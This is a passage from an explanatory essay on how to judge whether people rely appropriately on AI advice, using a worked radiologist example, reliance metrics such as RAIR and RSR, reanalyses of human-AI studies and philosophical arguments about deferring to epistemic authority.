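They also reanalysed two other studies. In one, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even a perfect reasoner would have gained little from the participants' own answers, and it would be unfair to blame the participants for failing to outperform the AI. The reanalysis also shows why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than showing them a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but the people who knew the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

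In the other study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found two differences that comparing accuracy alone does not show. People who answered first had a level of reliance closer to the best one, but they were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow the AI in.

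### A perfect reasoner with limited data

It may seem unfair to compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker, since nobody is one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how demanding that benchmark is. Real people sometimes do worse with an AI than without it, which could never happen to someone who knew exactly how their own judgement and the AI's advice were related to the truth and combined them perfectly.

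The benchmark is easier to defend as a measure of possible improvement than as a pass-or-fail test of people. It can show that a hospital has 26 points to gain, or that it has almost nothing to gain and should stop redesigning its screens. Hullman and colleagues also allow a less demanding version for experiments that can teach participants about the AI only through worked examples. In that version, the rational decision-maker should know only what those examples reveal. But this decision-maker still draws every conclusion the examples support, which is more than a busy radiologist will do.

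The shortage of data is a more serious problem. To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often the AI is right in each kind of case, and the more precisely they define the kinds, the fewer examples they have of each. In the table of information levels, the advice to follow the AI when it finds no bleed on a blurred scan is based on 10 past disagreements, of which the AI got 8 right. Its true success rate in such cases could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%, so not following the AI might be the better choice. The row about explanations is based on three scans.

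At the extreme, a calculation could treat every scan as its own kind of case. The rational decision-maker would then have the benefit of hindsight, and the policy standard would turn back into the per-decision standard. The benchmark for the 1,000 cases would rise to 960, because this decision-maker would choose correctly whenever either the radiologist or the AI was right. The radiologist's discrimination loss would double from 40 points to 80, even though the radiologist had done nothing differently.

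Guo and colleagues recognise this danger and call the result an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases together and checking that the patterns hold in data they set aside. Their published figures for the three experiments use the upper bound, but they report that the more cautious method supports the same conclusions. Discrimination was therefore probably the main problem in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but it is harder to say exactly how large the loss was.

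The benchmark can also be too low if the researchers leave out something that people can see. The more discriminating radiologist made 950 correct decisions, above the benchmark of 926. Luck might explain some of the difference, but more likely this radiologist noticed something about the scans besides the blur. The framework also covers only choices between two recommendations, so it doesn't apply when someone estimates a house price and then settles on a figure between their own and the AI's.

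Another objection is that the policy standard can excuse ignorance. Suppose a radiologist has never asked how the AI performs on blurred scans. Given only the AI's track record, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, so the radiologist seems to have done nothing wrong. A colleague who studied the AI's errors but occasionally misapplied what they learned would get a worse verdict, despite making more correct decisions.

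The obvious remedy is to judge people by what they could reasonably have found out. Learning about the blur would lead to 26 more correct decisions per 1,000, so a policy that includes finding out is better unless the effort outweighs the benefit of those extra correct decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a method for estimating the value of information that a person or an AI has available but isn't using, which could help identify such gaps.

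This remedy has to apply to lucky people too. Baron and Hershey observe that if a decision-maker should have gathered more information, that is just as true when things turn out well. A radiologist who never looked into the AI's weaknesses had a poor policy even in the months when it made no mistakes. But someone has to decide how much a radiologist ought to have found out, and the calculations can't determine that without a judgement about how much effort to expect from a person with a full day's scans to read.

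Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded definition, but would also accept researchers dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring overall performance instead. They note that two people can follow the AI every time it is right and never when it is wrong, yet still get very different results because one is better at the task. Measuring performance avoids arguments about what a person should have known, but it doesn't show whether a disappointing result came from poor judgement, poor information or bad luck.

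## When do the two standards give different verdicts?

For yes/no questions, the two standards give the same total. The final decision is right if the person accepts a right answer from the AI or rejects a wrong one, since rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. So every decision that the per-decision standard calls appropriate is correct, and every other decision is wrong. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the share of appropriate decisions in such a task equals team accuracy. The radiologist with 870 correct decisions, for example, accepted right advice in 850 cases and rejected wrong advice in 20.

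The rule with the best expected accuracy should also produce the most appropriate decisions, case by case. A hospital that only wanted to know which of two radiologists did better over a year could use either standard. The verdicts differ when someone grades a single decision, looks separately at how people handle right and wrong advice, or asks a question with more than two possible answers. They also differ when one kind of error is worse than the other.

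### From two rates to one total

Together, RAIR (how often people rightly switch to the AI's answer) and RSR (how often they rightly keep their own) determine how many of the 1,000 decisions are correct. Suppose that people never abandon an answer the AI has just confirmed. They then get all 690 shared right answers, plus a share of the 210 cases where only the AI is right and a share of the 60 where only they are:

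Correct decisions = 690 + 210 × RAIR + 60 × RSR

Raising RAIR by one percentage point adds 2.1 correct decisions, while raising RSR by one point adds only 0.6, because the AI is right much more often than the person when they disagree.

A person who follows the AI in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and resists it in 60% of those where it is wrong makes 690 + 168 + 36 = 894 correct decisions. That is six fewer than the 900 they would get by always following the AI, even though both percentages seem respectable.

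The person can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they switch to the AI's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If they had switched equally often but in randomly chosen cases, they would have averaged about 857 correct decisions, so their ability to tell right advice from wrong adds about 37. But overriding the AI that often at random would produce 43 fewer correct decisions than always following it, so the 37 gained don't quite make up for the loss.

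If the only alternative is to accept everything, then accepting everything is better by the policy standard, even though this person catches 36 of the AI's errors. But the person could instead override the AI only when they are most confident.

### When overriding pays

Each right override adds one correct decision to the AI's 900, and each wrong override takes one away. So a person does better than the AI only if their right overrides outnumber their wrong ones:

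60 × RSR > 210 × (1 − RAIR)

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this break-even rule applies to any yes/no task. The person with 894 correct decisions fails it because they overrode the AI correctly 36 times and wrongly 42 times.

To satisfy the inequality, the rate at which a person keeps their own answer when it is right (RSR) must be more than 3.5 times (210/60) the rate at which they keep it when it is wrong (1 − RAIR). For the person with 894 correct decisions, it is only three times as high (60% against 20%).

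A person with a RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 40% passes easily, because the RSR is eight times the 5% by which the RAIR falls short of 100%. This person overrides the AI rightly about 24 times and wrongly 10 or 11 times, and gets about 914 decisions right.

| | RAIR | RSR | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 900 |
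| Overrides often | 80% | 60% | 36 | 42 | 894 |
| Overrides seldom | 95% | 40% | 24 | 10.5 | 913.5 |

A researcher who measured only over-reliance would rank the last two people in the wrong order, because the person who seldom overrides the AI gives up 36 right answers for the AI's wrong ones, while the other gives up only 24.

The rule also limits how often a person can override the AI and still outperform it. The person is right in only 60 of the 270 disagreements, so if they override the AI in 120 or more of them, they cannot do better than the AI, however well they choose which ones to override.

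RAIR and RSR alone are not enough to tell whether a person's overrides increase the number of correct decisions. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that complementary performance also depends on how much the person and the AI could add to each other. Suppose the AI is weaker, so that it alone is right in 120 cases instead of 210 and its accuracy is 81%. The person with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 60% now gets 690 + 96 + 36 = 822 cases right, compared with 810 for the AI, so the same behaviour that lowered the total with the stronger AI now raises it.

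People can rely on an AI in very different ways and still get the same number of decisions right. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is correct in 70 of 100 cases and people who get 50 right with its help. Adding either of two kinds of explanation raises this to 60. With the first kind, people never over-rely on the AI. They follow only 30 recommendations, all of them correct, and reject the other 70, of which 40 were correct. With the second, they follow 90 recommendations, including all 30 incorrect ones, and reject 10 that were correct. Both groups would have done better to follow the AI every time, but the first mainly needs help recognising when the AI is right, and the second needs help noticing when it is wrong.

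Some real teams meet the break-even rule, and others don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes reviewers who used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant fails to respond. Wrong advice sometimes led the reviewers into errors they would have avoided without help, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or unassisted reviewers. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, by contrast, overrides were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

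### Grading a single decision

The two standards can give the same verdict on a year's work but different verdicts on a particular scan. A radiologist who uses the best rule from the blurred-scan example follows the AI in the 220 disagreements over sharp scans and overrides it in the 50 over blurred ones. All 270 decisions are appropriate under the policy standard, but 34 are inappropriate under the per-decision standard. In 22 of these, the radiologist followed the AI on a sharp scan when it was wrong, and in the other 12, the radiologist overrode it on a blurred scan when it was right.

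The standards also differ when a decision turns out well by luck. Suppose a colleague follows the AI every time, including on 50 blurred scans where the two disagreed. Under the policy standard, all 50 decisions are inappropriate, because the AI is usually wrong on such scans. But the AI happened to be right on 12 of them, so those 12 decisions are appropriate under the per-decision standard.

The standards can also differ about the 40 errors that the person and the AI share. All 40 count as over-reliance under the strict per-decision standard, but under the policy standard the person is at fault only if they could have noticed a sign that the shared answer was probably wrong.

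Looking at more cases doesn't remove these differences. Over 100,000 scans, the radiologist using the best rule would still make about 2,200 errors by following the AI on sharp scans where the two had disagreed. The patient in each case could ask whether the radiologist should have relied on the AI.

### When there are more than two answers

If a question has many possible answers, a person can reject a wrong one without knowing the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI adviser is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work out their own.

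For every 1,000 images, Avery and Blake both accept the AI's 100 right answers and reject its 900 wrong ones. Avery then correctly answers 80% of those 900, for a total of 100 + 720 = 820, while Blake correctly answers half of them, for a total of 100 + 450 = 550. By the per-decision standard, both people's reliance is practically perfect, but Avery's accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. Blake's reliance counts as appropriate even in the 450 cases where the final answer is wrong, because rejecting the AI's answer was right.

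Fok and Weld use this case to argue against outcome-graded reliance, but the policy standard doesn't separate Avery from Blake either. Blake has no better rule than to accept the AI's answer when it is right and try alone when it is wrong. Avery and Blake differ in their skill at sorting images, which no measure of reliance should be expected to capture. The case does show that neither standard can substitute for measuring accuracy.

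The standards do give different verdicts in a different example. Suppose a doctor is choosing among many diagnoses, and in a certain kind of case the AI's suggestion is right 40% of the time and the doctor's own best guess is right 25% of the time. The doctor can't tell which suggestions are right. Over 100 patients, accepting every suggestion gives 40 right diagnoses and rejecting every suggestion gives 25, so the policy standard favours accepting. But the AI is wrong about 60 of the patients, so under the strict per-decision standard a doctor who rejects every suggestion makes 60 appropriate decisions, while one who accepts every suggestion makes 40. A doctor trying to score well on that standard would therefore reject every suggestion and get fewer diagnoses right.

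This can't happen with yes/no questions, because if one answer is probably wrong, the other is probably right. Recording the first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues do, removes much of the problem because it excludes the 35 patients for whom neither the doctor nor the AI was right.

The two standards can give different verdicts even on yes/no questions when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If missing a bleed would be far worse than a false alarm, a radiologist may do best to treat a scan as suspicious even when the AI is probably right that it is clear. Judged individually, most of these overrides would count as under-reliance, because the scans would turn out to be clear.

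### When does appropriate reliance lead to better results?

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out how case-by-case reliance relates to complementary performance, which they call synergy. They start from the eight possible combinations of right and wrong answers in a yes/no task. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the person with 894 correct decisions.

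| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name of the pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 168 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 36 |
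| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 690 |

The term "beneficial over-reliance" can be confusing because it means rightly switching to the AI's answer, which neither standard regards as over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the competing terms and finds that the same behaviour is also called "appropriate reliance" and "correct AI reliance".

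Campagner and colleagues then define two conditions:

- *Human Correction* holds if, when the person overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. In other words, right overrides outnumber wrong ones.
- *Algorithmic Correction* holds if, when the person switches to the AI's answer, the person's first answer was wrong more often than right. In other words, right switches outnumber wrong ones.

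Their first theorem assumes that people always keep an answer they share with the AI. Under that assumption, the team does better than both the person and the AI exactly when both conditions hold. The proof starts from the fact that the team's lead over the AI equals right overrides minus wrong overrides, and its lead over the person equals right switches minus wrong switches. Both leads must be positive for the team to do better than both.

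If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself, because a team that does better than the AI must also do better than the person. This is the break-even rule again. If the person is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough for the same reason.

People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed, either correcting a shared error or spoiling a shared right answer. In a more general theorem, both leads increase by the number of shared errors corrected and decrease by the number of shared right answers spoiled. A team can therefore spoil some right answers and still succeed if it makes enough other corrections.

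To compare this with appropriate reliance, Campagner and colleagues set a threshold. They count reliance as appropriate if people who disagree with the AI usually accept its answer when it is right and usually reject it when it is wrong, meaning that RAIR and RSR are both above 50%.

Appropriate reliance in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for complementary performance, as the two people above show. The person with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 60% relies appropriately but does worse than the AI. They would need a RAIR above about 83% to do better. The person with a RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 40% does better than the AI, but doesn't rely appropriately because they accept most of the wrong advice that contradicts them.

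A further theorem lists eight situations in which appropriate reliance is meant to guarantee complementary performance, provided that people who abandon shared answers are right to do so at least half the time. Six of the eight do guarantee it:

- Wrong overrides and wrong switches are equally common, or right overrides and right switches are.
- The AI is more accurate than the person, and either wrong switches outnumber wrong overrides or right overrides outnumber right switches.
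- The person is more accurate than the AI, and either wrong overrides outnumber wrong switches or right switches outnumber right overrides.

For example, suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and wrong switches outnumber wrong overrides. If reliance is appropriate, right overrides outnumber wrong switches. They therefore also outnumber wrong overrides, so the team does better than the AI.

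In the other two situations, appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee complementary performance, contrary to the theorem as stated. In one, wrong overrides outnumber wrong switches and right switches outnumber right overrides. The person with 894 correct decisions is an example, with 42 wrong overrides against 24 wrong switches and 168 right switches against 36 right overrides. This person relies appropriately but still does worse than the AI. In the other situation, wrong switches outnumber wrong overrides and right overrides outnumber right switches, and a team that relies appropriately can do worse than the person alone. The theorem does hold in reverse for both situations. If people keep all shared answers, a team that achieves complementary performance must also show appropriate reliance.

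### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven earlier studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table gives accuracy and the number of overrides for each study.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
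| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The team did better than the clinicians alone in all seven studies, but better than the AI alone only in the last three. Human Correction was missing in the other four, where the clinicians' wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in those four studies and less accurate in the last three, though only slightly less for the spinal X-rays.

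In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians seem to have done worse than the AI because they rejected too much of its good advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. The researchers call this underperformance a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI contradicted them, so they were hardly deferring to it.

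The two standards disagree most clearly in the ulcerative colitis study. Clinicians rejected 345 (66%) of the 519 correct AI answers that contradicted their own. That is severe under-reliance by the per-decision standard, and it fails Campagner and colleagues' own test of appropriate reliance. Even so, clinicians using the AI were about 1.5 percentage points more accurate than clinicians alone, who were already more accurate than the AI.

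The clinicians had good reason to be sceptical. The AI was right in only 519 of the 1,154 disagreements, or 45%, so a clinician who knew only that record would have done best to always ignore the AI. These clinicians switched to the AI's answer 315 times, and were right to switch in 174 cases, slightly more than half. They therefore did better than if they had always ignored the AI, but they rejected most of its useful corrections.

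These studies can't really test the first theorem, because the theorem follows from arithmetic once people keep their shared answers. They are more useful as evidence of how often clinicians meet its conditions, but this evidence is limited. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, whose errors may follow a different pattern from a real product's. The gains for colitis and colorectal lesions were only about 1.5 and 3 percentage points. The 9-point gain for spinal X-rays involved a real system, but just seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images.

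Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at each case twice. In the colitis study, the team made 70 more correct decisions than the clinicians had made alone. Only 33 of these came from switching to the AI's answer. The other 37 were the net gain from cases in which the clinicians changed their answer even though the AI had agreed with it. Those changes corrected 52 errors and introduced 15. A comparison group that reconsidered each case without an AI would show how much of the gain was due to the advice.

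## What should people do when they cannot spot the AI's errors?

A person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones still has to decide how often to follow it. Suppose a radiologist follows the AI in a share *q* of the 270 disagreements, and the choice has nothing to do with whether the AI is right. The radiologist might toss a coin, or trust a hunch that is in fact worthless. On average, they gain a share *q* of the 210 cases in which only the AI is right and keep a share 1 − *q* of the 60 in which only they are right:

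Correct decisions = 690 + 210*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 750 + 150*q*

Every extra tenth of the disagreements in which the radiologist follows the AI therefore adds 15 correct decisions.

| Follows the AI in | Correct decisions | RAIR | RSR | Average of RAIR and RSR | Own right answers given up | AI's right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreements | 750 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 210 |
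| Half | 825 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 | 105 |
| 78% | 867 | 78% | 22% | 50% | 47 | 47 |
| All | 900 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 60 | 0 |

In the third row, the radiologist follows the AI in 78% of disagreements because it is right in 78% of them. Psychologists call this tempting mistake probability matching. It leads to 33 fewer correct decisions than always following the AI, because the radiologist doesn't know which 22% to reject, and about 47 of their 60 overrides are wrong.

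The average of RAIR and RSR is the same in every row because RAIR equals *q* and RSR equals 1 − *q*. This is reasonable for a measure of discrimination, since nobody in the table can tell the AI's correct advice from its errors. But the average gives the same score to someone who gets 750 decisions right and someone who gets 900 right, so it doesn't help people decide how often to follow the AI.

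Always following the AI is the best policy here, but it also produces every possible case of over-reliance by the per-decision standard, whether we count the 60 right answers the radiologist gives up or all 100 wrong answers they accept. This radiologist still makes fewer inappropriate decisions in total than any other in the table. The two standards conflict here only if someone treats over-reliance as the error to eliminate. A hospital that persuaded this radiologist to over-rely less would lose 3.5 of the AI's right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

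If the person were the better judge, the same calculation would favour never following the AI. Either way, someone who cannot tell when the AI is wrong gains nothing by following it only some of the time.

### Following more without judging better

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for yes/no tasks in which people see the case and the recommendation together. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of all its recommendations that a person follows. If the person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy is

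*Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*A*

As long as the AI does better than chance, this rises in a straight line as *A* rises. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its recommendations at random accepts 49 right answers in every 100 cases and rejects 9 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Following everything would give 70%. (The formula counts all recommendations, including those the person would have agreed with anyway, so its figures aren't comparable with those for the 270 disagreements.)

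A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that anyone has become better at judging the AI. If a hospital adds explanations that only persuade a radiologist who can't tell the AI's correct advice from its errors to follow it in 90% of disagreements instead of half, correct decisions rise from 825 to 885. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the effects on reliance and on accuracy separately. The hospital might be happy to gain 60 correct decisions however it got them, but it could have gained 75 by asking the radiologist to always follow the AI.

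Small trials can also mislead because a person may beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often this would happen if the person chose at random which recommendations to follow. If the AI gets seven of ten decisions right and the person follows seven of its recommendations, the chance is about 18%. Even with 100 decisions, the chance is about 31% if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows 95% of its recommendations.

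Schoeffer and colleagues' definition of over-reliance is hard to reconcile with their result. They say that people over-rely if they follow a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, because a person can only get every decision right if the two shares are equal. They apply this to an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. One group followed 86% of its recommendations and made 61.5% of their decisions correctly, so by this definition they over-relied. But Schoeffer and colleagues find that these participants chose which recommendations to follow about as well as random guessers. If they had followed fewer recommendations without getting better at choosing them, they would have done worse, and if they had followed all of them, their accuracy would have risen to about 67%. The level of reliance that Schoeffer and colleagues call optimal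 is best only for people who can always tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

### How strong a warning has to be

Most people can probably tell right advice from wrong to some extent, and experimenters have measured how well. If following wrong advice is as bad as overriding right advice, such a person does best to override the AI only when the evidence makes it more likely to be wrong than right. This test is hard to meet when the AI is good. The odds in a disagreement are 3.5 to 1 in the AI's favour, so a warning sign justifies an override only if it is more than 3.5 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

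Suppose the AI reports low confidence in half of the disagreements where it is wrong (30 of 60) and in a fifth of those where it is right (42 of 210). Low confidence is then 2.5 times as common when the AI is wrong, but the AI is still right in 42 of the 72 low-confidence disagreements. A radiologist who overrode it in all 72 would correct 30 errors and introduce 42, finishing with 888 correct decisions instead of 900. This radiologist has some ability to tell when the AI is wrong, but would make fewer errors by not acting on it.

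Two weak signs together may be enough to justify overriding the AI. Suppose the radiologist also feels unusually sure of their own reading in 30 of the cases where the AI is wrong and 42 of those where it is right. By itself, this sign is no better than the first. But if the two signs are roughly independent, they appear together in about 15 of the cases where the AI is wrong and only 8 of those where it is right. Overriding the AI only in those 23 disagreements would bring the total to 907.

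The more accurate the AI is, the stronger a sign of error must be to justify overriding it. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, a sign would have to be more than nine times as common when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A radiologist who kept the same habits while the hospital installed increasingly accurate systems would eventually do harm with overrides that used to help.

### The broken leg

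Psychologists had much the same argument long before AI systems gave advice. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Some psychologists objected to using formulas for individuals at all. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, thought it a fatal mistake to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then any particular one of them has an 80% chance of reoffending.

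Allport was right that the 80% describes a group, and that someone who knew more about the delinquent might give a very different figure. But a person who doesn't know more still has to predict something. Predicting that all of 100 such delinquents will reoffend gives 80 correct predictions. Picking 20 of them at random as exceptions gives 68 on average (64 of the 80 predicted to reoffend and 4 of the 20 predicted not to).

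Later studies mostly favoured the formulas. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, which cites a review of 136 studies. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians, and some of the rest were ties. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, base a "Golden Rule" on this record: given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so. They give the example of a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did.

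The Golden Rule applies only when both sides have the same evidence. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night, but the person using it has just learned that the professor has broken a leg. That person should not stick to the formula, because it doesn't include broken legs, perhaps because they are too rare to have affected the data. Almost nobody with a newly broken leg goes to the cinema, so this evidence easily outweighs the formula's odds of 9 to 1.

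Some radiologists have evidence like this. They may know that the patient fell down the stairs an hour ago, which an AI system that reads only the scan can't take into account. But people often think they have such evidence when they don't. In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl observed that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. They thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, though nobody had studied this properly.

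The fall makes a bleed more likely, but the AI may still be right that there isn't one. The philosopher Adam Elga suggests that people with evidence their adviser lacks should believe what the adviser would believe given that evidence. With some AI systems, a radiologist can find out how the answer would change by entering the fall and running the system again. With a system that accepts only images, the radiologist has to estimate how much the fall should change the answer, and it is easy to overestimate the importance of a fact that only you have noticed.

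### Deferring to a better judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz made a parallel argument about authority in general. He imagined someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, but who gives its view only some extra weight. This person makes mistakes at the authority's rate when the extra weight changes their mind, but at their own, higher rate when they still disagree. Raz concluded that to match the authority's record, they must let its judgement replace theirs every time.

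Linda Zagzebski applied this track-record argument to belief in *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, another's belief is authoritative for a person if they conscientiously judge that adopting it is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own reflection than working the matter out themselves. The authority's belief then replaces the person's other reasons instead of being added to them, which philosophers call *pre-emption*. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so a sufficiently accurate AI system could presumably be one too.

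Raz's argument leads to the right advice for the radiologist with no discrimination, whose overrides are wrong 78% of the time. But it assumes that the authority is still the better judge when the person continues to disagree, which can be false if the person has enough discrimination. The person with 914 correct decisions, who rarely overrides the AI, does better than they would by always deferring.

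Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point against Zagzebski, suggesting that a person could defer except when certain that the authority is wrong. One possible answer is that anyone who can reliably pick out an authority's mistakes must be the better judge of those cases, so the authority was never an authority on them. This saves the argument but reduces it to the advice to defer to better judges, which also follows from the policy standard. The person still has to work out where the other judge is better.

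Lackey also objects that authorities can be plainly wrong. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's word has replaced all of the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds left for refusing.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a limited form of deference, in which an expert's judgement replaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's field and that the expert has already taken into account. A patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's assurance that they feel none, because the patient knows about the pain in a way the doctor can't. But a patient should not reject a medical judgement merely because it seems absurd, since some true judgements seem absurd. Grundmann's example is a rope tied tightly around the equator. If the rope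 is made 12 metres longer, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which most people find very hard to believe.

This defence is less convincing for AI systems than for human experts. Grundmann assumes that the expert has normally considered everything the layperson knows, but a system that sees only the scan has not. Whether absurdity is a good sign of error also depends on the system. If the AI were wrong in 12 of the 15 disagreements where its answer struck the radiologist as absurd, overriding it in those 15 would raise the total from 900 to 909. Grundmann does allow people to reject outrageous judgements when the evidence that someone is an expert is weak, and a hospital that has just installed an AI system may have only weak evidence of how it performs there.

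The main alternative to pre-emption is to treat the authority's view as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) reviews the criticism of pre-emption and considers what duties people might still have towards a better judge if they reject it. A radiologist who weighs the evidence will usually still follow the AI, because most warning signs are too weak to outweigh odds of 3.5 to 1. But she can add two weak signs together, as in the 23 cases of low confidence and an unusually sure reading, which she could not do if she discarded each sign because the AI is the better judge.

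### Why confidence is not enough

People cannot reliably avoid this record-keeping by letting either the person or the AI decide, depending on which reports more confidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that neither this rule nor almost any other of its kind can come with a guarantee.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is yes, and that both are *calibrated*. For example, when a calibrated radiologist gives scans a 90% chance of showing a bleed, 90% of them do. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no, always giving the same answer for the same pair. It uses no information about how the person's estimates and the AI's are related. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate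 of the two. They prove that the only rules that meet even this low standard are those that essentially always defer to the same party.

The example below adapts their proof method to the rule of trusting whoever is more confident. In each of the first three rows, the first party is the person in half of the scans and the AI in the other half.

| Scans | Truth | First party's chance of a bleed | Second party's chance of a bleed | Answer under the rule |
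|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No bleed | 90% | 20% | Bleed (wrong) |
| 72 | Bleed | 90% | 100% | Bleed (right) |
| 2 | Bleed | 20% | 100% | Bleed (right) |
| 18 | Either | Certain and right | Certain and right | Right |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 80 scans to which they give a 90% chance of a bleed, 72 show one, and of the 10 to which they give a 20% chance, 2 do. Each of them is wrong on 5 of the 100 scans, but the rule is wrong on 8, so it does worse than either would alone.

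The rule fails because a party that is right 90% of the time overall can be right less often when the other party disagrees. In this example, all the errors that either party makes at 90% confidence fall in the 8 scans where the other leans the opposite way. The effect is smaller in the 1,000 cases, where the AI is right 90% of the time overall but only 78% of the time in disagreements.

The theorem leaves one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, they are right whatever the other party thinks, so it is safe to go with them. Based on this, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors, of which the broken leg is roughly an example. Lackey's suggestion is very similar. But being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. Before relying on feeling certain, a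 radiologist would need a record of how often they were right when they felt that way.

The result concerns only guarantees across every possible setting, so a rule that fails in an invented setting may still work well in a particular hospital. It also covers only yes/no questions in which every error counts equally. Peng and colleagues note that it doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, and that averaging the two estimates does meet the low bar if probability estimates are scored by their squared error.

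They identify two conditions that allow people to combine judgements successfully in other settings. One is independence, as in a jury whose members each lean towards the right verdict and err separately. A hospital can't count on this when its radiologist and its AI look at the same scan. The other is knowledge of how the two sets of answers relate to each other and to the truth, which a hospital can collect. An example is the discovery that the AI is usually wrong when the two disagree about blurred scans.

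### What always following costs

Under the policy standard, then, people who cannot tell the AI's correct answers from its errors should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are. They then add nothing to its answers, so if accuracy is the only reason for having the radiologist there, it is hard to see what the hospital is paying for. This is a reason to question the job, but it doesn't justify overriding the AI at random to seem useful. The hospital may also want a person there for other reasons, such as to answer for the decision, though it is debatable whether someone who always defers can do that.

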